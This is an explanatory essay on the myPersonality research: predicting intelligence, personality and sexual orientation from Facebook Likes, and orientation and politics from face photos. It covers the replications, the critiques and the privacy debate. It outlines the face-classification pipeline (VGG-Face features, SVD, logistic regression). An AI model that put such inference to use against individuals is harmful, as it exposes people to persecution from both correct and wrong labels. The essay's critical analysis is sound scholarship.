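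Golbeck presented this as a hypothesis, and it is a good one, partly because researchers could test it. If she is right, fans of the page should be friends with each other far more often than chance would predict, and the link with intelligence should weaken as the page spreads beyond the first groups of friends who liked it. Another page about the same fries, started by somebody else, might have no link with intelligence at all. *Birds of a feather do flock together*, a later paper on the myPersonality project's publication list, looks at similarity of personality among friends and couples. It supports the general idea of homophily, that people tend to befriend others like themselves, but does not cover this page.

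The link may also be due to chance. Only 1,350 people, about one in 43 of the sample, took the intelligence test, so a page with 430 fans would have had around ten who took it. The average IQ of ten random people is typically within five points of 100, but about one such group in a thousand will average 115 or more. The researchers had 55,814 pages to search, so a list of the most striking ones will probably include a few that are there by chance. The main text of the paper doesn't report how many test-takers had Liked Curly Fries.

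Even the researchers disagreed about how seriously to take the link. The University of Cambridge described it as strong, though seemingly random. Science News called it weak and reported that Kosinski was eager to explore it. The Week's *Facebook: Sketchy revelations from the things you 'Like'* reported that Stillwell had told the *Los Angeles Times* that the team hadn't come up with a reason for the link and that it might be "statistical noise".

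Luck cannot explain the overall correlation of 0.39, because cross-validation tests a model on people whose data were not used to fit it. Individual pages are noisy predictors, and the model predicts by combining many of them.

This is also why a single Like is weak evidence. If fans of Curly Fries had an average IQ of 105, which would be a large difference for one page, about 37% of them would still score below 100. Most users never Liked the page, so deleting it from the model would barely change the predictions for them.

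Likes can also lose their predictive value as fashions change. *The Colbert Report* went off the air in 2014, and a model trained on Likes from 2012 would have learned nothing about whatever replaced it. Publicity could make a Like less informative even faster. The Week advised readers who wanted to look smart to forget the eyeglasses and show their love for curly fries, and anyone who Liked the page for that reason would have made it a slightly weaker sign of intelligence.

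### Age, gender and schooling

Sinan Aral, who studies how information spreads through social networks at New York University, told Science News that the study's methods were sound but lacked a comparison. He asked whether he could predict people's politics just as well from only their age, state and gender. The same question applies to personality and intelligence. Likes predict gender almost perfectly and age rather well, so a model could be predicting a trait from the user's gender and age alone.

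How much age or gender could explain depends on how strongly the trait varies with them. If a trait had a correlation of 0.2 with gender, gender alone would explain 4% of its variance. Likes explain 18% of the variance in openness, so most of that result would remain. For a trait predicted with a correlation of 0.30, Likes explain 9%, and gender could account for nearly half of that. Aral's question therefore matters most for the weaker results.

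The lists suggest that background plays a part. Apart from people's names, every page on Stillwell's list for high agreeableness has some connection to religion or morality, from "Christianity" and "The Book Of Mormon" to "Pornography Harms", while "Atheism / Satanism" appears on the list for low agreeableness. In the 2013 paper, fans of Hello Kitty were more open than most users but less conscientious, less agreeable and less emotionally stable. They also tended to be a little younger, and more of them were Democrats or African American. The model can't separate the influence of personality on Likes from the influence of the background that people with that personality share.

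For intelligence, the most likely hidden factor is schooling. Many Americans read *To Kill a Mockingbird* in high school, and someone who Likes "I Love Being A Mom" in her early twenties is less likely than her former classmates to be at university. Stillwell's slides list schools and degrees among the details that users donated, so a comparison with education was possible, at least for users who had filled them in, but the 2013 paper doesn't include one.

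Related research suggests the comparison would have been worth making. Settanni, Azucar and Marengo, in *Predicting Individual Characteristics from Digital Traces on Social Media*, pooled studies of personality and found stronger correlations in those that also used demographic details such as age, gender and location. The studies differed in other ways too, so the demographic details may not fully explain the difference. Bjerre-Nielsen, Kassarnig and colleagues (2021), in *Task-specific information outperforms surveillance-style big data in predictive analytics*, found that a smaller amount of relevant information predicted students' academic performance better than a large amount of behavioural data.

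If Likes reveal schooling and schooling predicts test scores, anyone who has a user's Likes can estimate an IQ score the user wants to keep private. But a company that already knows a customer's date of birth and degree might learn very little more from the Likes.

Kyllonen and Kell argue that when nothing depends on a test, people differ in how hard they try, and their scores reflect effort as well as ability. Users of myPersonality took the intelligence test, a set of abstract puzzles, for fun, and nobody checked whether they were concentrating. Some of the 0.39 correlation may therefore come from Likes predicting how hard people try at an online quiz, rather than their ability.

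### The reaction in 2013

The paper appeared online on 11 March 2013, and newspapers and magazines covered it at once. The Week collected the responses. Sam Gosling, a psychologist at the University of Texas, called it "a landmark study", because every Like or comment on Facebook leaves a record that machines can measure. Nicholas Christakis, then at Harvard, told the *Los Angeles Times* that the paper was "alarmist" and that more sensitive information was already online.

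Christakis was mocking a warning by Kosinski and colleagues that such predictions, even incorrect ones, could endanger a person's "well-being, freedom, or even life". The warning makes more sense for sexual orientation or religion, which some governments persecute people for, than for extraversion. Facebook's spokesman, Fred Wolens, found the results "hardly surprising", since social scientists could already draw conclusions from a bumper sticker or a yard sign. They could, but someone has to see each sticker or sign, while software can go through the Likes of millions of people without their knowledge. Kosinski and colleagues emphasised this difference.

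Adam Steinberg of the marketing firm Silverpop told Science News that anything that helped companies understand their customers was valuable. Stillwell said in the university's press release that he would keep using Facebook but might be more careful with its privacy settings.

Gosling and Christakis could both be right, since they were judging different things. The method was a new and powerful way to study personality in tens of thousands of people without a laboratory, but with a correlation of 0.4, it was only a modest threat to any one person's privacy.

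### Later attempts to predict intelligence

Since 2013, researchers have often tested predictions of personality but rarely predictions of intelligence. In a 2016 search, Settanni and colleagues found 26 papers on personality and three on intelligence. The three had a pooled correlation of 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.38. The 2013 study, one of the three, found a correlation just above that range, so the other two must have found weaker links on average.

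Three studies are much less support than a meta-analysis usually provides, and Stillwell co-authored all three. They were the 2013 study, the team's work on website choice and Facebook behaviour, and a paper that estimated intelligence from profile pictures. Settanni and colleagues ran several checks for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, and found no sign of it, but such checks could hardly have detected it with only three studies.

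In an independent Russian study, *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, Panfilova and Turdakov (2024) recruited 1,358 users of the social network VK, almost exactly as many people as had taken the intelligence test in 2013. Participants took a verbal test and a Raven test of logical thinking, the same type of puzzle myPersonality used. The researchers collected 753,252 of their posts and reposts, trained neural networks to predict the scores, and used several methods to find which details influenced the predictions.

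The networks' estimates of verbal intelligence depended partly on the average length of the words in a user's posts and on age, which had more influence than any other personal characteristic. Aral had suspected something similar about politics, where a person's age may be enough to predict some of what a model infers from online behaviour. For logical thinking, the networks relied more on the number of words in posts and on activity such as friends, likes and comments. They gave higher scores to people who posted less at weekends and shared fewer joyful or surprised posts.

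Panfilova and Turdakov suggest that intelligent people show less emotion and waste less time online. That goes beyond their evidence, because their methods explain how a model reaches its predictions, and a model can rely on habits peculiar to a few hundred volunteers. Unlike the 2013 models, the Russian models used the number of pages a person followed and not which pages they were, so no single page, such as the one for curly fries, affected the predictions.

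## Sexual orientation: from Likes to faces

Likes distinguished some groups of people far more accurately than they predicted test scores. Kosinski and colleagues reported the yes-or-no results as AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column of the table shows how much of the first group the model would flag at a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of the second group. Guessing would flag 10% of the first group too. The column assumes that the model's scores follow bell curves of equal spread in both groups.

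| First group / second group | AUC | Share of first group flagged |
|---|---|---|
| African American / Caucasian | 0.95 | 85% |
| Men / women | 0.93 | 79% |
| Gay men / straight men | 0.88 | 65% |
| Democrats / Republicans | 0.85 | 57% |
| Christians / Muslims | 0.82 | 51% |
| Lesbians / straight women | 0.75 | 37% |
| Relationship status, smoking, drinking, drug use | 0.65 to 0.73 | 23% to 34% |
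| Parents separated / stayed together | 0.60 | 18% |

Kosinski and colleagues suggest that gay and straight men behave more differently online than lesbians and straight women do. They think relationship status is hard to predict because it changes more often than gender or orientation. The prediction of whether a user's parents had separated is the weakest, and it is imprecise because it was based on only 766 people, with a rough 95% range for the AUC of 0.56 to 0.64. They still found it remarkable that Likes could predict parental separation at all. People whose parents had separated were more likely to Like statements about relationships, including a promise to want nobody but the current partner.

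### Who counted as gay

Kosinski and colleagues used the "Interested in" field of Facebook profiles to class users interested only in their own sex as homosexual and users interested in the opposite sex as heterosexual. They don't explain how they treated users interested in both.

The study labelled men as gay if their profiles said they were interested in men. Under 5% of these users had Liked explicitly gay pages, such as "Being Gay" or the No H8 Campaign, a protest against California's ban on same-sex marriage. The No H8 Campaign was one of the best predictors of male homosexuality, but so few people had Liked it that the model had to rely on popular pages that reveal much less, such as "Britney Spears" and "Desperate Housewives". Men who Liked the Wu-Tang Clan or the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal were more likely to be straight.

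Several weak clues can add up to strong evidence. Suppose that 12% of gay men and 4% of straight men Like Britney Spears, which are invented figures. A man in this sample has a 4.3% chance of being gay before anyone looks at his Likes, and a Britney Spears fan has a 12% chance. If he also Likes two other pages that are three times as popular among gay men, and the three Likes are independent within each group, his chance rises to 55%. Real Likes are not independent, since someone who Likes one pop star probably Likes others, so each page adds less than this. But Kosinski and colleagues had good reason to warn that avoiding openly gay pages may not keep a person's orientation private.

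### What 88% means for 10,000 men

The "88% of cases" in the 2013 abstract means that, given one gay man and one straight man, the model correctly tells which is gay 88% of the time. It does not mean that the model identifies 88% of gay men, or that 88% of the men it picks out are gay.

Suppose 430 of 10,000 men are gay, the same proportion as in the 2013 sample. If the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal spread, an AUC of 0.88 means their averages are 1.66 standard deviations apart. A cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of straight men is 1.28 standard deviations above the straight average. This is 0.38 standard deviations below the gay average, so 65% of gay men score above the cut-off.

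| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay men | 279 | 151 | 430 |
| Straight men | 957 | 8,613 | 9,570 |
| All men | 1,236 | 8,764 | 10,000 |

Only 279 of the 1,236 flagged men are gay, so the precision is 23%. The list is still informative, because a flagged man is five times as likely to be gay as a man picked at random. The model labels 8,892 men correctly, or 89%, and the closeness of this figure to 88% is a coincidence. Labeling every man straight would be correct for 95.7% of them but would identify no gay men.

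With a stricter cut-off that wrongly flags only 1% of straight men, the model flags 109 gay men and 96 straight ones. Just over half of the flagged men are then gay, but the model misses three-quarters of the gay men. For women, the AUC and the base rate (2.4%) are both lower, so at a 10% false-alarm rate only about one flagged woman in 12 would be a lesbian.

A wrong prediction can harm someone as badly as a correct one. Kosinski and colleagues point out that a retailer's offers to customers it thinks are pregnant could, in some cultures, put an unmarried woman in danger from her family, even if she isn't pregnant. Similarly, in a country that persecutes gay men, the first list above would endanger 957 straight men as well as 279 gay ones.

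### From Likes to photographs

In September 2017, six months before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Kosinski and Yilun Wang, both at Stanford, posted a paper in which software judged sexual orientation from photos of faces more accurately than people did. MIT Technology Review reported it that week in *Facial recognition is getting incredibly powerful and ever more controversial* (2017), and The Economist put the subject on its cover. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* published the paper in 2018.

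The two researchers collected 35,326 photos from public profiles on an American dating website. About half showed people looking for a partner of their own sex, and the researchers assumed those people were gay. They used only white faces because, according to The New Yorker, the site supplied too few others for a meaningful analysis.

The 2018 study used VGG-Face, a neural network (software that learns patterns from examples) that other researchers had trained to recognise the same person in different photos. A different researcher, Dawei Wang, later repeated the procedure and described its steps in *Where Do We Come From?* (2022). VGG-Face converts each face into 4,096 numbers. Singular value decomposition, the method Kosinski had used on Likes, compresses these to 500, and a logistic regression uses them to estimate the probability that the person is gay. The method was much like that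 of the 2013 study, but used photos instead of Likes.

With one photo per person, the AUC was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. With five photos, it rose to 0.91 and 0.83. Human judges who looked at the same photos scored 0.61 for men and 0.54 for women.

On average, the faces that the software rated most likely to belong to gay people had features more typical of the other sex, such as narrower jaws in men and larger jaws in women. Kosinski and Yilun Wang offered an explanation based on the prenatal hormone theory, which holds that unusual hormone levels in the womb influence both a person's face and their orientation. In an early version of the paper, quoted in The Conversation's *Gay-identifying AI tells us more about stereotypes than the origins of sexuality*, they claimed "strong support" for the theory.

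Kosinski and Wang later retreated from this. In *Author Note*, their replies to critics, last updated in March 2022, they write that their results don't prove the theory and that they never meant to study the origins of sexual orientation. But Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, quote the original paper as aiming to "advance our understanding of the origins of sexual orientation".

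### Face shape or choice of photo

Critics soon proposed a simpler explanation, that gay and straight people groom and photograph themselves differently. In January 2018, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell published *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*. Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell worked on machine learning at Google, and Todorov is a psychologist at Princeton who studies first impressions. The three surveyed 8,000 Americans, using 77 yes-or-no questions such as "Do you wear eyeshadow?" and "Do you have a beard?".

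Gay men and lesbians wore glasses more often than straight people, and were more likely to say they liked how they looked in them. Straight men under 31 were 75% more likely than their gay peers to have a beard, goatee or moustache, but among men in their forties the difference disappeared. Fashion explains that pattern better than prenatal hormones do. Kosinski and Yilun Wang had suggested that straight men's darker skin in the photos might come from testosterone, but the survey found that straight men were 29% more likely to work outdoors.

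Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then built a deliberately crude model to compare with the neural network. Given a lesbian and a straight woman, it guessed that the one who wore eyeshadow was straight, and chose at random if both or neither did. It was right 63% of the time. With six more survey questions, including ones about hair length and lipstick, a simple model was right for 70% of pairs, close to the neural network's 71% from one photo. This is a strong result, but they reported it only for women. For men, the network was right for 81% of pairs, and they gave no comparable figure from the survey.

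They also suspected that the camera angle affected how the faces looked. If straight men tend to take selfies from slightly below, their chins look larger and their noses shorter, which matches the differences that Kosinski and Yilun Wang had attributed to anatomy.

Kosinski and Wang accept that grooming plays a part, but they argue that VGG-Face should ignore passing details such as lighting and hair because it learned to recognise people across different photos. They report that the outline of the face alone gave over 70% accuracy for men and over 60% for women. They also got comparable results on Facebook photos, which suggested that dating photos were not unusually revealing.

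The Facebook check is weaker than it sounds because the men in it were unusually open about being gay, and some may have shown it in their choice of profile picture. According to Gelman and colleagues, the check used around 900 photos of men who were looking for a male partner and had Liked at least two pages such as "I love being gay". Fewer than 5% of the gay users in the 2013 study had Liked any page of that kind.

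### Two replications

Two researchers repeated the face study with new photos. Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, used 20,910 photos from dating sites, not limited to one country or ethnic group. Dawei Wang collected 31,762 photos of white Americans from a dating site and reported the results in a dissertation and in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022). Both found that software could tell gay from straight people better than chance, though its accuracy for men with one photo was well below that in the original study.

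| Study and method | AUC, men | AUC, women |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, one photo | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Original study, five photos | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Leuner, one photo | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Leuner, three photos | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Leuner, one photo blurred to 25 pixels | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Dawei Wang, average over each person's photos | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Dawei Wang, five photos | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Dawei Wang, 12 details such as smiling and glasses | 0.55 | 0.61 |

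In Leuner's data, women were easier to classify than men, the reverse of the original result. Leuner suggests that this may be because the photos included some transgender women who were attracted to men. The face outline, which Kosinski and Wang had cited as evidence for an anatomical explanation, was among the worst predictors in the replication, and the eyes were the best. If the software were mainly detecting the effect of hormones on bone structure, the same parts of the face should have mattered in both studies.

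The blurred photos are the strongest evidence for the critics. Leuner shrank each photo to a grid of five by five pixels, which leaves little more than patches of colour, and the AUC was still 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women. Dawei Wang covered the centre of each photo with a growing rectangle, and the model did better than chance even when only a border with 3.3% of the image remained. Gay men's photos were brighter than straight men's, and the background was brighter by about as much as the face. A difference in skin tone would not brighten the background, so gay men were probably choosing different settings, lighting or filters.

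Wang calls some of these effects "huge", which overstates them. When the photos were blurred to 16 by 16 pixels, the AUC was 0.62 for women and 0.59 for men. The blurred photos kept a little over half of the full photos' advantage over guessing, but if scores follow bell curves, the average scores of gay and straight people of the same sex are less than half a standard deviation apart.

Some of Leuner's other tests weaken the critics' case. Measured head angles correlated with orientation at 0.16 at most, so camera angle alone can't explain much, although the data set already excluded faces turned too far from the camera. When Leuner balanced the numbers of gay and straight men with beards or glasses, the AUC for men hardly changed. Leuner also ran the models on pairs of photos in which Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell had changed their make-up, glasses, beards and camera angle to match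 stereotypes. Each model gave both photos of a person the same label, but the test involved only three people, with similar lighting and clothes in each photo.

So presentation and photography account for a good part of the signal, and nobody has shown how much anatomy adds. Dawei Wang argues that dating photos can't settle the question, and recommends standardised laboratory pictures without glasses, hair or background. Earlier research on human judges also suggests that presentation matters. According to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, people in one study picked out gay men with about 58% accuracy from photos on social media, but with only 52% accuracy when the men's friends had posted the photos.

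Kosinski and Wang think the distinction between facial shape and grooming matters little for privacy. People make many choices about grooming without thinking, they write, and hiding every revealing habit might mean changing one's whole way of life. This is true for people who are already openly gay. But the people most at risk are those who hide their orientation, and for them the distinction matters a great deal. A closeted man on a straight dating site can't hide the shape of his jaw, but he may well choose the same kinds of photo as the straight men there. Neither the original study nor the replications tested people who were hiding their orientation, so the most worrying use of the method remains untested. The 2013 study of Likes didn't test them either.

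### How many of the people flagged would be gay

Gelman, Mattson and Simpson objected to applying the face study's accuracy figures, which came from a set of photos in which half the people were gay, to a population in which gay people are a small minority. They imagined a test that correctly classifies 90% of gay people and 90% of straight people, in a population that is 4% gay. It would flag 13.2% of people as gay, and only 27% of those flagged would be gay. Even a test that caught every gay person would need to classify about 96% of straight people correctly for half of those it flagged to be gay. Gelman and colleagues called the classification results interesting and did not reject them.

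Kosinski and Wang answered with their own example, in which the software ranked 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, from five photos each. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 were gay, as were 23 of the top 30 and nine of the top 10. A user who wants only a short list of near-certain cases can therefore get one, but the list will miss most gay men.

The result depends on the example's assumption that 7% of men are gay. If the scores of gay and straight men follow two bell curves with an AUC of 0.91, 44 of the 100 highest-scoring men are gay, close to Kosinski and Wang's figure. With the 4% that Gelman and colleagues used, 27 of the top 100 are gay, and about seven of the top 10. It isn't obvious which rate is right, because that depends on whether "gay" refers to identity, desire or behaviour. In the survey by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, about 6% of people identified as gay or lesbian and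 about 4% felt attracted only to their own sex, but 10% of men and 20% of women reported some same-sex attraction.

Several critics objected to the study's categories. Sandelson (2018) wrote that Kosinski and Wang never defined sexual orientation and treated it as fixed. Gelman and colleagues wanted at least a third category for people the software could not classify with confidence. They also argued that "gaydar" began as a way for gay people to recognise one another through signals that others would miss, so a test without the social setting leaves out much of what it is supposed to measure.

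Kosinski and Wang compared their accuracy with the 85% accuracy of mammograms. The comparison is misleading, partly because far fewer than half of a population may have the condition being predicted. Another reason is that a woman with a suspicious mammogram can have further tests to show whether she has cancer, but no further test exists for a man whom software has labelled gay. Kosinski and Wang also confuse two measures in their reply. They agree that a model with an "accuracy of 91%" does worse than calling everyone straight, which would be right 93% of the time, but their 91% is an AUC and can't be compared with that figure.

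### A challenge to the original data

In December 2024, Gelman published an anonymous reanalysis of the original data, *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, on his blog, Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science. The critics shuffled the order of the shared data five million times and repeated the step in which Kosinski and Wang removed people to balance the groups. The number of gay men never fell below 3,994, but the paper reports 3,947. When the critics shuffled a later version of the data once and refitted the model, every AUC was below 0.57, compared with 0.81 and 0.71 in the paper. They believe that someone altered the data.

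Gelman did not check the reanalysis and doubted that its explanation was the only possible one. Kosinski and Wang had removed some variables and added random noise to protect the people in the photos, and had warned that results might differ slightly. These changes can't easily explain a fall in AUC from 0.81 to below 0.57. An error in the reanalysis might, because the AUC would drop to nearly 0.5 if the shuffling mixed up which face belonged to which person, but someone would have to run the code to check whether this happened.

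The replications are better evidence about the general claim, because they used other photos. Both got AUCs well above 0.57 for men and women. Dawei Wang's replication is not entirely independent, since he thanks Kosinski among the editors and reviewers of his papers, but Leuner's thesis has no such connection. If the anonymous critics are right, the published figures are unreliable, but software can still do much better than chance on dating photos.

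### Politics from faces

Kosinski then applied the method to political views in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (2021), using photos of 1,085,795 people from Facebook and from a dating site in the United States, Canada and Britain. The Facebook users had taken a personality questionnaire online between 2007 and 2012, when myPersonality was running.

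The AUC for telling liberals from conservatives was 0.72 among American dating-site users and 0.73 on Facebook. People who try the same task get about 0.55. For the Facebook users, a single photo predicted political orientation better than a 100-statement personality test, which gave 0.66.

Age, gender and ethnicity are visible in a face, and in the United States older people, men and white people are more often conservative. Sinan Aral had asked in 2013 whether these traits could predict politics as well as Likes did. Kosinski tested this for faces by comparing only people of the same age, gender and ethnicity. The AUC fell by about 3.5 percentage points on average, to between 0.65 and 0.71. He did not match people by where they lived, so some regional differences may remain.

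Head angle, facial expression, glasses and facial hair together gave only 0.59. Kosinski concedes that a fuller list of such details might explain the whole result. In a later study he tried to rule them out with standardised photos of people with neutral expressions, the kind of test Dawei Wang wanted for sexual orientation. Both software and human judges could still predict political views to some extent. In PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence can predict political beliefs from expressionless faces*, Kosinski said that much of the signal in profile pictures probably comes from how people present themselves, but that the new result pointed to "links between stable facial features and political orientation". When the researchers applied the model from the standardised photos to ordinary pictures of 3,401 politicians, its predictions correlated only weakly with their politics (about 0.13, or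 less than 2% of the variance).

### Warning or instructions

Two American LGBTQ organisations, the Human Rights Campaign and GLAAD, called the 2017 study "junk science". Kosinski called the criticism "knee-jerk", and he and Wang later described the groups' press release as irresponsible. The two sides disagreed about whether the method worked and whether anyone should have published it.

Kosinski and Wang say the results disturbed them and they thought hard before publishing. "We did not build a privacy-invading tool," they write. They used free software, public photos and standard methods, so anyone able to misuse the technique could already have done so. They argue that companies and governments already knew what facial recognition could reveal, but that gay people did not. Kosinski told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2021) that he and Wang were "surprised — and scared", and he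 presents his work on faces as a wake-up call.

They have some evidence for this. Leuner, a master's student, reproduced the method with a smaller data set, which suggests that it takes no special resources. Kosinski and Wang also cite several patents, including one by their critic Todorov, to show that the technology was already in use. But a patent shows only that someone has claimed an invention, not that a government is using it to look for gay people.

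Todorov's objection, as Leuner reports it, holds even if the method fails, because merely discussing whether software can read character from faces might encourage repressive governments to try. Leuner adds that the idea alone is enough to frighten the people such a government might target. The critics can call the research both worthless and dangerous without contradiction, because a police force that believes in a bad test will still arrest people based on it, as Kosinski and colleagues had warned in 2013.

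Greggor Mattson, the sociologist who wrote with Gelman and Simpson, found it patronising to present the study as sounding the alarm. In a comment on Gelman's blog, he said that queer artists and organisations and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had already been studying the danger. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues objected to the publicity for a different reason. They write that after the study appeared, Kosinski claimed that software would soon measure intelligence, political views and criminal tendencies from faces. Someone who wanted only to warn the public would have had less reason to advertise abilities that nobody had shown the software to have.

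The two sides disagree less than they seem to about the main danger. Leuner argues that even if software is no better than people at guessing someone's orientation, it can do so for millions of faces. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also worry about mass surveillance, and Privacy International highlighted that part of their essay in *Questions continue about study claiming that AI can infer sexual orientation*.

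Kosinski and Wang credit the 2013 paper with getting Facebook to hide users' Likes within weeks, though the timing doesn't prove that the paper was the cause. Hiding Likes was a simple remedy, but faces are harder to hide. Kosinski and Wang doubt that privacy laws will stop hackers or foreign intelligence services, and conclude that gay people's safety will depend on tolerance and human rights. Laws can still bind companies and police forces that operate openly, and the European Union now bans systems that use biometric data to infer a person's sexual orientation.

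## Computer against friends and family: the 2015 comparison

In January 2015, Kosinski and Stillwell published *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* with lead author Wu Youyou, a doctoral student at Cambridge. The paper compared predictions from Likes with the judgments of people who knew the person. This was a harder test for the software than the later face study, where the people it outperformed were looking at photos of strangers. Science News wrote in *Using Facebook ‘likes,’ computer pegs people’s personalities* that a program may know you better than your colleagues, your family "and even your spouse".

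### Who judged whom

The data again came from myPersonality. All 86,220 volunteers had answered the app's 100-statement Big Five questionnaire, and 70,520 of them had usable Likes. The team predicted scores from Likes using LASSO regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, leaving most pages with a weight of exactly zero. They used 10-fold cross-validation, so the model that predicted each person's scores was trained on about 63,000 other people.

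The human judges were friends and relatives on Facebook, whom volunteers could invite to describe them on a form with 10 statements, two for each trait. Of the volunteers, 17,622 had one judge and 14,410 had two.

The sample included 70,520 volunteers with Likes and 17,622 with a friend's rating, but the researchers put the overlap at only 1,919 people. The main figures therefore compare the computer's accuracy on one group with the friends' accuracy on a mostly different one. Both groups used the same app, so they were probably similar, although people who invite others to rate them may be easier to judge than people who don't.

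### Agreement with the person's own score

Averaged over the five traits, the computer's predictions correlated with people's own scores at 0.56, and the friends' ratings at 0.49. The researchers expected an accuracy of 0.56 for someone with 227 Likes, their figure for the average Facebook user. Accuracy rose with the number of Likes and reached 0.66 for people with more than 500.

Youyou's team could not use the app's data to measure how accurately colleagues or spouses judge personality, so it took those figures from a 2007 meta-analysis by Connolly, Kavanagh and Viswesvaran. The team then calculated how many Likes the computer needed to outperform each kind of judge.

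| Judge | Correlation with the person's own score | Likes the computer needed |
|---|---|---|
| Work colleague | 0.27 | 10 |
| Friend | 0.45 | 70 |
| Roommate | 0.45 | 70 |
| Friend or relative on myPersonality | 0.49 | about 100 |
| Family member | 0.50 | 150 |
| Spouse | 0.58 | 300 |

For the average user, the computer was slightly less accurate than a spouse (0.56 against 0.58), but the difference was not statistically significant. The University of Cambridge fairly announced that only a spouse "rivalled" the computer, but it opened the announcement by claiming that the computer made better judgments than "even your partner". That claim holds only for people with 300 Likes or more. In the 2013 sample, only about a fifth of users had 250 or more, and the median was 68. With 68 Likes, the computer is about as accurate as a friend and less accurate than a parent or sibling.

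The spouses in the table also rated different people from the ones the model judged. Their ratings came from earlier studies that used other questionnaires. To show that a computer judges personality better than a spouse does, researchers would need to have both judge the same people.

The gap between the computer and friends is small. Ryne Sherman, a psychologist who reviewed the paper before publication, discussed it in *Does a Computer Know Your Personality Better Than Your Friends?* (2018), on the website of Hogan Assessments, a company that sells personality tests. Sherman wrote that if you rate yourself above average on a trait, your friends will guess this 74.5% of the time and the computer 78%. Those percentages are 50% plus half the correlation, a shortcut that suits traits with only two values. For scores that follow a bell curve, the figures are 66% for friends and 69% for the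 computer. Sherman's conclusion still holds, since the computer is right for only about three more people in a hundred.

### Ten questions against a hundred

In the week the paper came out, Splinter's *Computers don't know your personality all that well* objected that neither correlation was impressive on a scale that runs up to 1. It added that the friends had answered only 10 questions, so they might understand people better than their correlation of 0.49 suggests. Guilford's Quartz article, *Facebook data know you better than your own mother*, noted that the researchers admit the short questionnaire may have captured only part of what friends know.

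Youyou and colleagues allowed for some of this by correcting for the questionnaires' unreliability. They divided each observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With 0.91 for the app's long questionnaire and an assumed 0.6 for the friends' form, the corrected correlation of 0.49 would correspond to an observed correlation of only about 0.36.

The computer gained much less from the correction. The researchers treated its predictions as free of measurement error and corrected only for the volunteers' questionnaire, which would raise a correlation from about 0.53 to 0.56. So the friends compare better with the computer in the published figures than they would in the raw data. The correction also explains a little of the improvement on 2013, when the best correlation for any personality trait was 0.43, uncorrected and measured against a 20-statement test.

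But correcting for noise can't capture what a friend knows about things the questionnaire left out. Two statements about conscientiousness might cover tidiness but not keeping promises, so a friend's knowledge of whether someone keeps promises wouldn't count.

Friends also differ in how generously they rate. Suppose two people both give themselves 4 for agreeableness. One has a generous friend who gives them 5, and the other has a strict friend who gives them 3. The friends may see the two people in the same way, yet their ratings differ by two points, which lowers the correlation. The correction for reliability doesn't remove this effect, because it uses a measure of how consistent one friend's answers are with each other, and a generous friend is consistently generous. The computer avoids the problem by applying the same weights to everybody.

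The computer had a further advantage because it was trained on other volunteers' self-reported scores, which could be flattering. If fans of a certain self-help author tend to think they are more organised than they are, the model will predict the inflated score and be counted as accurate. The friends had seen no scores, and their form asked what the person was like, not how the person would answer. The researchers could have made the comparison fairer by asking friends to guess the volunteers' answers. They could also have trained a second model on friends' ratings to see whether Likes predict how other people see someone.

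Treating the questionnaire as the right answer also means counting any disagreement as the judge's mistake. *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being* later compared the 2015 study's predictions for 9,327 people with their own scores, and interpreted a small difference as a sign that someone was presenting themselves authentically on Facebook.

### Agreement between judges

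Psychologists also check how well judges agree with each other, because if two people describe you differently, at least one must be partly wrong. Two friends' ratings of the same volunteer correlated at 0.38, close to the 0.41 in the 2007 meta-analysis. To get two computer judges, Youyou and colleagues split the Likes at random into two halves and built a separate model from each. The two models' predictions correlated at 0.62. These figures were also corrected for measurement error.

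The two computer models clearly agreed with each other more than human judges did, but the comparison favors the computer. Both models used the same method, learned from the same questionnaire scores, and saw the same sort of evidence about each person. A school friend and a colleague know someone in different settings, and may disagree because the person behaves differently in each. Two judges can also agree because they share a bias, so high agreement alone is weak evidence of accuracy.

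Disagreement between friends can be useful, because averaging their ratings partly cancels out their separate errors. If each friend's ratings correlate at 0.49 with the person's own score and at 0.38 with each other, the average of two friends' ratings should correlate with that score at 0.49 × √(2 / 1.38), or 0.59. That is higher than the computer's 0.56 and about the same as a spouse's. Three friends would reach 0.64. These are corrected figures, so real friends filling in 10-statement forms would do less well. The researchers had two ratings for 14,410 people but compared the computer only with one friend at a time.

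In Stanford University's *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality than friends*, Kosinski attributed the computer's success to its ability to retain and analyse vast amounts of data, and the researchers added that people give too much weight to one or two examples. That may be part of the explanation, but if the computer simply organised the same information better than a friend does, the friend's opinion would add little to its prediction.

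The 2015 data suggest the opposite, as Sherman noted. The researchers calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related after removing whatever each shares with a third. Friends' ratings still correlated at 0.42 with people's own scores after controlling for the computer's predictions, and the computer's predictions still correlated at 0.38 after controlling for friends' ratings. So friends' ratings and Likes contain largely different information about a person.

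Using both judgments should therefore work better than using either alone. Starting from the computer's 0.56 and adding what friends contribute gives a combined correlation of about 0.66. Starting from the friends' 0.49 and adding the computer's contribution gives 0.59. The two estimates differ because the partial correlations come from the 1,919 people with both kinds of judgment, while the 0.56 and 0.49 come from larger groups.

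### Prediction of life outcomes

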